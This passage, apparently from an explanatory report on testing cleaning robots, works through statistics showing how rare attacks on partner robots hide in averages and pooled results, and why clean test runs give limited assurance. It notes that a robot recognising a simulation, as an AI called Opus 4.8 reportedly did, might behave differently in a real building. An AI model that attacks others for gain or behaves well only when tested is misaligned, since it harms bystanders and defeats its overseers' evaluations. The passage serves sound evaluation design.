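It should also record which robot attacked first, so that it can tell retaliation from an unprovoked attack.

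A robot can have a good average result even if it occasionally attacks its partners. Suppose one robot never attacks, while another attacks a peaceful partner in 2% of rounds. Dirt appears at 6 units a minute, and each attack causes a 10-minute outage.

| Result | Never attacks | Attacks in 2% of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average total output | 72 | 71.76 |
| Tested robot's average score | 36 | 36.28 |
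| Partner's average score | 36 | 35.48 |
| Lowest score in any round | 36 | 10 |
| Harm per hour | 0 minutes | 1 minute |

The attacks lower total output by only 0.3%, and the attacker has the higher average score. But if 100 offices each ran such a pair for eight hours a day, there would be about 80 attacks a day.

Rare attacks are also easy to miss. A robot that attacks in 2% of rounds has about a 13% chance of making no attacks in 100 rounds. Pooling the results from all 60 combinations doesn't solve this, because a robot that attacks in half the rounds of one combination and never in the others would have an overall attack rate of only 0.8%. The office therefore needs to look at each combination separately.

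Even 6,000 rounds without an attack would leave some risk. If the chance of an attack were the same in every round, that result would show with 95% confidence that the chance was below about 0.05%, which could still mean two attacks a day across the 100 offices.

That calculation also assumes that real offices resemble the test. If the simulator has no doors, it can't show whether a robot would shut a rival in a side room. Five kinds of partner can't represent every cleaner that other companies might build. The results also don't show why a robot held back, and it may have done so only because the test gave it too little to gain. A robot that can recognise a simulation, as Opus 4.8 often did in the vending contest, might behave differently in a real building. If the robot keeps learning or receives new software, the office would have to repeat the tests.
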